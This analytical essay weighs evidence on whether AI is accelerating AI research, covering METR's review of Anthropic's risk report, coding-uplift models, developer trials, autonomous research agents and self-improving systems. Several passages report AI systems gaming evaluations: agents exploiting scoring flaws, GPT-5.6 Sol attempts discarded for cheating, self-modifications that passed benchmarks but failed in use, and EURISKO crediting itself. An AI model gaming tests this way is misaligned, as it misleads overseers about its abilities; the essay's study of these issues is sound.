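Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR thought the report understated what was happening, a more alarming verdict in which Anthropic had no obvious interest. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

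### Other ways to explain the doubling

Part of the apparent speed-up on METR's public chart may be a one-off jump. Ord pointed out that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he found that progress was about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well.

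How much a jump raises the measured rate of progress depends on when it occurs. Mythos Preview arrived about halfway through the year that METR measured. If models are evenly spaced over a year, each point of a jump in the middle adds about 1.5 points a year to the slope of a fitted straight line. A nine-point jump would therefore be enough to make a steady 15 points a year look like 29. If the jump were half that size, the true rate would be about 22 points a year, or roughly one and a half times the old rate.

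This is compatible with METR's finding about compute. Training compute can grow at its usual average rate but still increase unevenly, if a company waits and then trains one very large model. But as dprkay accepts, METR's evidence suggests that a jump is not the whole explanation, because later models continued to improve quickly.

The public has not seen most of those later models. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at about 1.7, and adding newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. thezvi acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single step at Mythos and no other change in the pace. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend, but they may not be fully independent evidence. Two of them share dates with public models, so dprkay infers that they are versions of the same underlying model.

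Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the chart was the main evidence Anthropic had left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR said the redacted evidence made its staff take the doubling more seriously. This is a reason to give the finding more weight than the chart alone would justify, though outsiders can't tell how much more.

METR also warned that Anthropic's baseline may be too low. If the company progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, a normal pace afterwards would look fast. With an underlying rate of 18 points a year instead of 15, for example, 29 points would be a 1.6-fold acceleration. Anthropic's speed-up does look smaller when measured against its rivals' models than against its own past. It may have been catching up, or its models may have been less closely tuned to the tests. Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on METR's result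 using public data, but ended up convinced by it.

OpenAI's record shows a much smaller change. Progress on its internal version of Epoch's index has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), compared with 14 in Epoch's estimate, which goes back to late 2024. OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily, so heavy use alone does not seem to double a company's pace.

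The cause of the late 2025 change is especially unclear. METR itself thought causes other than AI probably played a large role at that stage. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion about an earlier acceleration. A passage in a Hacker News thread started by andsoitis, apparently from the documentation for one of the company's spring 2026 models, attributes the gains to specific advances that human researchers made without much help from the models of the time.

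Reasoning models came from a change of method, and on Epoch's three measures they have scored higher and improved two to three times as fast ever since. This weakens Rodriguez's argument that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up in Anthropic's scores but cannot explain why it lasted. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before reasoning models appeared, so part of the speed-up could be a delayed effect of that change of method. But Anthropic's scores began rising faster in October 2025, well after the shift to reasoning models began and around the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. This timing fits METR's explanation better but does not rule out the change of method.

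The AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it could also exaggerate the improvement in broader ability. METR also noted that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects on the world, which is a reason to suspect the opposite. Neither possibility has been quantified, and the published range of 1.3 to 3 covers only well-specified tasks.

### A steady line at Google DeepMind

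Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

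A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, seemed to give a different account. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains.

The two statements may differ because the situation changed over those weeks, or because one is a measurement and the other is an executive's impression. They could also both be true, because AI can contribute a great deal to progress without making it faster than before. In the earlier example, the laboratory's percentage rate of improvement had halved by the time its algorithms were four times as efficient. If AI doubles the pace at that point, the rate returns to its original level. The capability index shows a straight line throughout, even though half of the current progress depends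 on AI.

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic. METR could compare the company only with its own past, but AI's contribution is the difference between what the company achieved in 2026 and what it would have achieved that year without AI. If the research had become harder in the meantime, the rise from 1 to 2 would understate that contribution.

### From twofold progress to a tenfold research speed-up

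Cotra, who works at METR, estimates that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about ten. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) explains how this is consistent with overall progress only doubling. AI assistance does not directly supply more chips or data, and faster researchers still have to share the same computers and look for ideas that are increasingly hard to find. AI must therefore speed up the research itself by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress.

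A simple calculation illustrates how one could reach a figure near ten, though it is not Cotra's own model. Suppose better software has been responsible for half of all progress and compute for the other half, as Davidson and Houlden assumed in their simulation. If compute keeps contributing at its old rate, software progress has to triple for total progress to double. If λ is 0.5, tripling software progress takes nine times the research effort, which is close to Cotra's answer. Here λ has to account for both duplicated work and the shortage of compute for experiments.

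| Overall progress | Required software progress | Required research effort if λ = 0.6 | Required research effort if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 4.3 times |
| 2 times as fast | 3 times | 6.2 times | 16 times |
| 3 times as fast | 5 times | 15 times | 56 times |

The result is very sensitive to its inputs. Ord's reading of the chart implies a research speed-up of around three or four times, while the top of METR's range could imply more than fifty times. The table also attributes the whole increase to AI. If AI caused only 80 percent of it, as METR guessed, the required effort with λ at 0.5 falls from nine times to less than five times.

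Linch notes that Cotra's figure is close to the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but METR had a low opinion of the polls, and the table's range is wide enough that it would have agreed with many answers. The tenfold figure also cannot support the claim that AI doubled Anthropic's progress, because the calculation assumes that doubling. The calculation is useful because it shows that a large research uplift is compatible with a much smaller gain in overall progress.

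### A higher rate or a rising one

Linch thinks the companies may soon see a fourfold speed-up, then an eightfold one. Even if AI caused the whole doubling at Anthropic, these larger speed-ups would not follow, because a doubled rate does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

METR got its figure of 1.9 by comparing the slope of Anthropic's scores before October 2025 with the slope afterwards. The fitted line bends only once, so it can't show whether progress kept accelerating after that date. The result is therefore consistent with either a one-off speed-up or the start of a long acceleration. METR did see signs that some growth rates had recently increased further, and it could not rule out much faster progress within six months. But it published no estimate of a second acceleration, and a single year contains few models from which to make one.

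The other reason is that other things at Anthropic were changing too. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that does not show that progress would speed up if compute stopped growing. In the earlier example with r at 0.8, handing the research to AI made progress five times as fast for as long as the laboratory doubled its chips every year. That effect is far larger than any anyone has measured at Anthropic, and it would still have begun to fade as soon as chip deliveries stopped growing.

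## What AI contributes to research, and whether improved systems are better at improving

A company's overall rate of progress depends on its staff and chips as well as its AI, so METR could only guess at AI's share of the doubling at Anthropic. Another way to find AI's contribution is to look at the research work itself. Activity is the easiest part of that work to measure, but it is the weakest evidence of progress.

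### Eight times as much code

At Anthropic, the amount of code merged per engineer per day barely changed from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

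Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic says this work would not have happened without AI, so it didn't save the company four years of labor.

OpenAI's use of AI agents, measured by the amount of text they process, grew about 22-fold in the six months to July 2026, according to its *GPT‑5.6* (2026). Coding's share of its research compute grew 100-fold over the same period, but that share must have started below 1 percent, so the growth partly reflects how little OpenAI had used coding models before. OpenAI cautions that neither figure measures research progress.

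OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach counts as much in this figure as one that finishes a project. The number of experiments per researcher was also at its highest since January 2025, though researchers had more chips to run them on.

Researchers at OpenAI have been asking their colleagues for technical help less often, which is a more convincing sign that agents are useful. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for technical help, and one team has ended its sessions to work on other improvements. But people still had to step in at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning.

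### From code to research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that even a crude count of code reveals a good deal about research output. Suppose researchers spent a share β of their time on coding before they had AI, and the amount of code they produce has since risen by a factor M. (This β is unrelated to the one in the Jones equation.) If AI helps with nothing except code, a standard economic model gives

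$$\text{research uplift} = M^{\beta}$$

With M at 8 and β at one half, each researcher gets 2.83 times as much done.

The formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, σ, is exactly one. The earlier example of an eightfold rise in code showed that very different values of σ can give similar answers, and Kwa's calculations show to what extent this is true.

| σ | AI must make coding faster by | Share of time then spent coding | Research uplift |
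|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5 percent | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17 percent | 2.8 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50 percent | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83 percent | 2.9 |

If σ were zero, researchers would need code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding would then free only the half of their time they used to spend on it, so they could at most double their output of code, not multiply it by eight. Kwa concludes that σ is at least about 0.5, because it is hard to believe that AI makes coding more than 23 times as fast or that Anthropic's staff spend less than 17 percent of their time on it. This is some evidence against a strict bottleneck within a researcher's day, but it doesn't show whether researchers can do without experiments.

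The result depends much more on β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median answer people gave him. The formula gives an uplift of 2 if β is one third, and 4.3 if it is 70 percent.

The eightfold figure is also open to several objections:

- AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. At the central estimate of 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.1.
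- People may produce a lot of code that is barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have built things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool for displaying how the tasks in a project depend on one another.
- The model assumes that researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done, but some may write more code because AI has made it fun.

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and output has more than tripled since. He also tried a version of the model where AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, which lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. His central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

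An uplift above two therefore seems likely but not certain. The company's overall research and development would speed up by less than the uplift, because research also needs compute. Using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa converts an uplift of 2.83 into overall research and development that is 1.77 times as fast.

### Trials of productivity

A controlled trial can measure productivity without these assumptions. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

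AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is mainly of historical interest, but the gap between perceived and measured speed is still a reason to be careful with surveys. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, for example, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and in a later poll the figure was 12. Anthropic cites METR's work on how people overestimate AI's speedup as one reason to think the true figure in March was somewhat lower than four.

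METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together did more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

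In February 2026 METR warned that these figures were unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who did, between 30 and 50 percent told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change how much time AI appears to save. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take ten hours by hand and nine with AI, and two that each take twenty hours by hand and two with AI. AI would cut the total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37 percent. If the developer leaves the last two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10 percent.

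METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more developers. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and others found it hard to record their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI probably sped up developers by early 2026, and that its estimates are probably too low, but it considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the effect.

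This problem gets worse as AI becomes more useful, because developers lose more by working without it. METR considered assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but even fewer would agree to take part, and the results would be less precise.

### Research toward a fixed goal

AI can also do research on its own, and it does best when someone has already defined success. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of these speedups depends on how inefficient the original code was, but we can compare the models fairly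 because they all started from the same code.

In a more ambitious test, Anthropic asked agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Anthropic reported that two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, while nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring that nobody had anticipated. Their methods also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

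In July 2026 OpenAI introduced the RSI Index, which measures a model's ability to do AI research. It covers debugging research systems, speeding up low-level code, running machine-learning experiments and improving other models. GPT-5.5 scored 41.7 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best model, scored 57.9 percent.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna (small model) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
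| Debugging OpenAI's research | 50.0 | 50.8 | 68.3 |
| Writing efficient kernels | 29.3 | 22.4 | 61.1 |
| Training a small language model (NanoGPT) | 2.7 | 1.7 | 9.7 |
| Improving a model after its initial training | 38.8 | 29.6 | 50.3 |
| RSI Index | 41.7 | 41.9 | 57.9 |

OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them, as Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) points out. The index is not a simple average, which would be about 47 for Sol. Luna scored worse than GPT-5.5 on three of the four tests and less than a point better on debugging, yet its index is slightly higher. The formula must therefore give debugging a lot of weight, rescale some of the scores, or include tests that are not in the table.

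Sol improved on all four tests, but the 57.9 percent figure does not measure how close the model is to automating research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the GPT-5.6 models reached even the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. METR (2026) likewise did not believe that Sol would make fully automated AI research possible. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of its next flagship model, do not include a score on the index.

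OpenAI also said that Sol had helped with the later stages of Luna's training, saving its researchers several weeks. The Decoder reports that Sol did this autonomously from a fairly vague prompt. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page system card does not mention this work.

### Research without a fixed goal

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could answer a research question without a score to measure their progress. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running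 costs, and additional credit to run experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the result as if it were a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but engineering was not the obstacle. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments with very little help, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the original researchers.

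The agents did much worse at deciding what to do when those hypotheses ran into problems. They began with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and abandoned them too soon. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours and, with more than 100 hours left, wrote a paper arguing that no method of that kind could work. The paper's reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

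AI reviewers had rejected draft after draft, often for the same reasons as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. If AI reviewers can distinguish good papers from bad ones, developers could train models on their feedback and might improve them quickly. But two bad papers are not enough to show that they can, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected both.

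Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. Sol used real-world data, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial data, but Sol's paper, like the first agent's, lacked an original contribution. Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly.

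The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, both of which may have made them harsher. Some members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These biases probably don't explain the agents' unspent budgets or abandoned plans, which are visible in the logs. A bigger uncertainty is how much AI progress depends on this kind of research. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well.

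Models have improved a great deal since these experiments. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work with software, Sol scored 22 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 65 percent two months later. The more recent evidence on open-ended work is less impressive:

- In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers considered the papers good enough or borderline for a workshop but not for a main conference, and rated their novelty low.
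- *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a benchmark of open scientific problems for models that include Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Sol. In early experiments, agents often stopped before they had a complete answer, so the researchers restarted them up to five times.

Anthropic has some evidence that models' research judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent. But these were all cases where the researcher had chosen badly, and in 127 others where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 percent of the time.

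### Systems that improve themselves

Even a model that did all of this well might owe its ability entirely to the people who trained it. The loop is recursive only if an improved system is better than its predecessor at making the next improvement. Companies do not publish that comparison for their main models, but researchers have built small closed loops where they can test it.

Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia developed the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It starts with a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that lets it read files, edit them and run tests. The agent rewrites this code but does not change the language model. The system tests each new version on programming benchmarks and adds successful ones to an archive, from which it picks agents to rewrite themselves next. The archive branches like a family tree, so a later version can descend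 from one that was not the best of its time.

The final agent more than doubled the original's score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, solving 30 percentage points more of the tasks. Because the agent improves itself by programming, a better programmer is plausibly also better at self-improvement. But SWE-bench only measures bug fixing, which takes different skills from designing a better agent.

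In AIDE², a system from the company Weco, an inner agent runs machine-learning experiments while an outer loop changes the inner agent's tools and instructions and keeps the changes that score better. According to Noqta, the outer loop ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner agents on the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. In eight days and 100 steps, the outer loop produced seven successively better versions and rejected about 90 percent of the changes it tried. The best versions beat an agent that Weco's engineers had refined for two years, including on benchmarks that the loop had not used for selection, so the gains transferred to new tasks.

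Luck alone could produce about seven records in a row, even if the search was not getting better at searching. Suppose the original agent and 100 new versions all had random scores, with no version building on any other. On average, about four of the new versions would still beat everything before them, and seven or more would do so in roughly one run in ten. The result on unused benchmarks is good evidence that the agents improved, but the number of records is not evidence that the outer loop got better at improving them. Huxiu notes that nobody has shown the improved agents to be better at producing the next version.

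It is also hard to tell whether the gains shrank. The Darwin Gödel Machine's total gain of 30 points does not show how much each round added. On a test capped at 100 percent, gains must eventually shrink even if the improver keeps getting better. The two strongest versions of AIDE² were AIDE47 and AIDE85. If the numbers refer to steps, the loop was still producing improvements late in its run.

Systems that change the model itself have a similar limit. STaR, from 2022, has a language model write out its reasoning on a set of problems, keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and trains the model on them. A better model solves more of the problems, so it has more correct attempts to train on. But a fixed set of problems gets easier as the model improves, so the model has less and less to learn from it.

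A rising score can also come from exploiting the test. In 1981 Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that wrote and evaluated its own rules. One rule added its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something useful, and soon had almost the highest possible rating. Modern systems have the same problem. METR discarded so many of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts for cheating that its estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from 13 to 11,400 hours. Weco used hidden tests to discourage cheating, and Huxiu reports that they made it less common but did not stop it. Sakana AI has seen self-modifications that passed benchmarks and then failed in actual use.

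Improving an agent is even harder when no benchmark defines success. Before the final shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to study the failures in their pilot runs and improve the agent software. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to fix the main problems.

The best evidence that a system can become a better improver comes from *Hyperagents* (2026), which extends the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each of its agents has one part that does tasks and a second part that can rewrite both. After the system had improved itself on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, it was still good at building agents for grading Olympiad-level mathematics. When the researchers transferred the two parts separately, nearly all of the benefit came from the part that does the rewriting, so the system had learned something about improving agents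 that was not specific to the original tasks. In another experiment, earlier improvements added to the gains from further self-improvement in a new setting.

This is much closer to recursion than a higher benchmark score, but it does not show that the returns exceed the threshold. In the Jones equation, a better improver raises the pace only if its advantage outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. *Hyperagents* does not claim to have established self-accelerating improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that, across the field, some systems have become better at improving themselves in limited settings, but none has done so in a way that reliably accelerates.

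## What evidence would show robust returns

A system may get better at improving itself and still not be good enough to keep the loop going. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much each new model would have to add to a laboratory's research for the loop to continue, then compared that estimate with what Anthropic's researchers had reported.

### The 15 percent threshold

Their condition multiplies three quantities:

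$$\text{return to research} \times \text{response of research effort to capability} \times \text{response of capability to efficiency} > 1$$

The return to research is r, which Cunningham and colleagues set to one, as in the earlier example where efficiency and research effort both triple every year. The last term is 6.5, so a one percent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and doubling efficiency adds about 4.5.

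With these values, the product reaches one if the middle term is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra index point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Suppose a laboratory doubles its efficiency and gains 4.5 points. Its research effort then roughly doubles too, which is just enough to make the next doubling arrive as quickly as the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would have been met if the newer model had made Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

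To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues started from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, nobody had conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff had since reported a fourfold uplift from Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, and the product of the three terms is 0.56. The loop would have to be 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself.

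Cunningham and colleagues found this reassuring but expect the gain per point to keep rising. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year. If the gain per point had climbed evenly from zero in February 2025, it would have reached about 17 percent by the end, which is above the threshold.

### The weakest inputs

The middle term is by far the weakest, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it. They consider the fourfold uplift very likely an overestimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one literal reading of the claim, in which Anthropic would be as well off without AI assistance if its technical staff did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research considers an effect of this size very unlikely.

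The calculation also combines figures for two models, since the survey was about Mythos Preview but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview were 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain would be 7 percent per point.

Research effort includes experiments as well as labour. If labour accounts for a third of it, a fourfold uplift in labour raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point.

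The threshold also depends on r. If r is 0.7, each point has to add 22 percent to research effort, and if r is 1.5, it has to add only 10 percent. If r is about 1.8, which is within the range of published estimates, the reported 9 percent would already be enough.

The value of one for r may be out of date, because it leaves out the recent growth in compute for running AI researchers. If this compute takes a tenth of research spending and grows 100-fold in a year, while everything else triples, research effort grows 4.3-fold. If efficiency still only triples, r falls to 0.76 and the threshold rises to 20 percent. But efficiency may also be growing faster now, which would push r back up.

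The figure of 6.5 has the best data behind it, but it comes from the effect of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise the index as much as an equivalent increase in compute. If better algorithms raised it only half as much in a laboratory with no new chips, the threshold would double to 31 percent.

### Naam's larger shortfall

The futurist Ramez Naam was more sceptical. He calculated in the same month that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he noted that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

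Estimating the middle term differently is enough to produce a gap this large. Cunningham and colleagues describe a method that uses spending instead of surveys. If a company divides its budget sensibly, one percent more of any input should raise research effort by one percent multiplied by that input's share of spending. Older estimates imply that a model one index point better is worth 15 to 30 percent more AI labour. If AI labour takes a tenth of research spending, each point adds only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort. The loop would then have between a tenth and a fifth of the strength it needs, which matches Naam's range.

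The figure of one tenth is a guess, because companies don't publish this share. If r is one, the share would have to exceed half before the loop could sustain itself, even if each point were worth 30 percent more AI labour.

The spending method probably underestimates the gain per point at the moment. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for internal coding suggests that it had been spending far less on AI labour than that labour was worth. Surveys tend to give estimates that are too high, because people overestimate how much AI helps them. The true gain may well lie between the two.

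In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam also cites evidence about research output, noting that OpenAI's AI use per researcher, measured in text processed, had grown 124-fold while experiments per researcher had grown only 1.6-fold. If research effort had risen 1.6-fold over 16 index points, the gain would again be 3 percent a point, and the loop would be five times too weak. However, the number of experiments depends on the supply of chips and does not capture any improvement in researchers' choice of experiments.

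### What METR's finding changes

METR reported after both calculations that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. This conflicts with Naam's argument, as summarised in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, that AI progress showed no sign of acceleration.

The size of the speedup from AI gives another way to estimate the loop's strength. In the earlier example of a fading loop with a growing stock of chips, a loop of strength s eventually makes the pace 1/(1 − s) times what it would have been without AI. At a strength of 0.56, the pace would more than double. At Naam's 0.1 to 0.2, it would rise by only 11 to 25 percent. METR's best guess implied that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which corresponds to a strength of 0.4. The doubling therefore fits the 0.56 estimate better than Naam's, but it does not require a self-sustaining loop.

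This inference has two weaknesses. The formula gives the long-run pace, but Anthropic's research effort may still be rising rapidly, and harder problems may not yet have slowed its progress. A weaker loop could then produce the same doubling for a while. The doubling is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If the true figure is 1.4 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the loop's strength is about 0.23, only slightly above Naam's range.

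The newer surveys do not show the gain per point rising either. The uplift that Anthropic's staff reported rose from 4 to 12 between March and October 2026. At Anthropic's recent pace, its index would have gained about 17 points in that time, so uplift rose about 7 percent per point. Part of the reason the gain per point has not risen is that faster progress spreads the same uplift over more points.

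A similar calculation applies to the tenfold uplift that Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from METR's report. She assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the research effort. That is compound growth in research effort of 4 percent for each of the 29 points that Anthropic gained in a year.

| Basis for the estimate, with r at one | Extra research effort per index point | Strength of the loop | How much stronger it would have to be |
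|---|---|---|---|
| AI labour takes a tenth of spending | 1.5–3 percent | 0.1–0.2 | 5–10 times |
| Cotra's tenfold uplift, over one year | 4 percent | 0.26 | 3.9 times |
| Rise in staff's reported uplift from 4 to 12 | 7 percent | 0.42 | 2.4 times |
| Original fourfold uplift | 9 percent | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| Threshold | 15 percent | 1 | – |

Cotra draws a much more alarming conclusion, that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But she notes that faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. The table suggests that the uplift has not grown fast enough to speed up progress further, though a year's average could hide a recent rise.

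### Five tests

A better estimate of the loop's strength would still describe only one moment. To show that returns are robust, researchers would need several kinds of evidence that agree. The table gives the result to expect from each test in four cases. Except in the first row, these are the results expected after analysts have removed the effect of hiring and new chips.

| Test | Diminishing returns | One-off speed-up | Growth spurt | Self-sustaining acceleration |
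|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace with staff and chips fixed, or their growth subtracted | Slows from the start | Jumps once, then slows | Rises for a while, then slows | Keeps rising |
| Successive model generations | Equal gains take longer each time | Gains come faster once, then no faster | Gains come faster for several generations, then slow down | Gains come faster with every generation |
| Growth in research output from one doubling of efficiency, divided by the growth the next one needs | Below one | Above one once, then below | Above one, then falls below | Stays above one |
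| Tasks that are hard to check | Little change | May improve faster once | Fall further behind | Speed up too, perhaps later |
| Other laboratories | Speed up only if their inputs do | Make a similar jump with similar tools | Speed up, then stall at a similar point | Keep speeding up, even with different methods |

**Inputs from outside.** METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's doubling, but training compute is only part of the outside inputs. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, some sceptics responded that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Much of that spending could go to experiments, which METR's finding does not cover. A company could avoid this dispute by giving one research group a fixed staff and set of chips for a year and upgrading only its AI models. If the group's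 progress kept speeding up, neither hiring nor new chips could explain it.

The estimate of Anthropic's speed-up rose with each recent set of models. thezvi cites at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, then about 1.7, then 1.9. Continuing acceleration would produce such a series, but so could a single jump in pace that became easier to measure as new models arrived. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to find that the pace increased a second time, then a third. Even then, the acceleration could be temporary, though each further generation that showed an increase would rule out the shorter periods of acceleration.

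**Gains per unit of effort.** Progress per researcher or per dollar would fail this test in all four cases, because ideas get harder to find in all of them. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found each unit of AI progress costing more than the last. But rising costs alone do not show that a loop will fade. In the earlier accelerating laboratory, each doubling of efficiency takes 41 percent more research than the last, but the larger AI workforce gets 52 percent more done, so the ratio in the table is 1.07.

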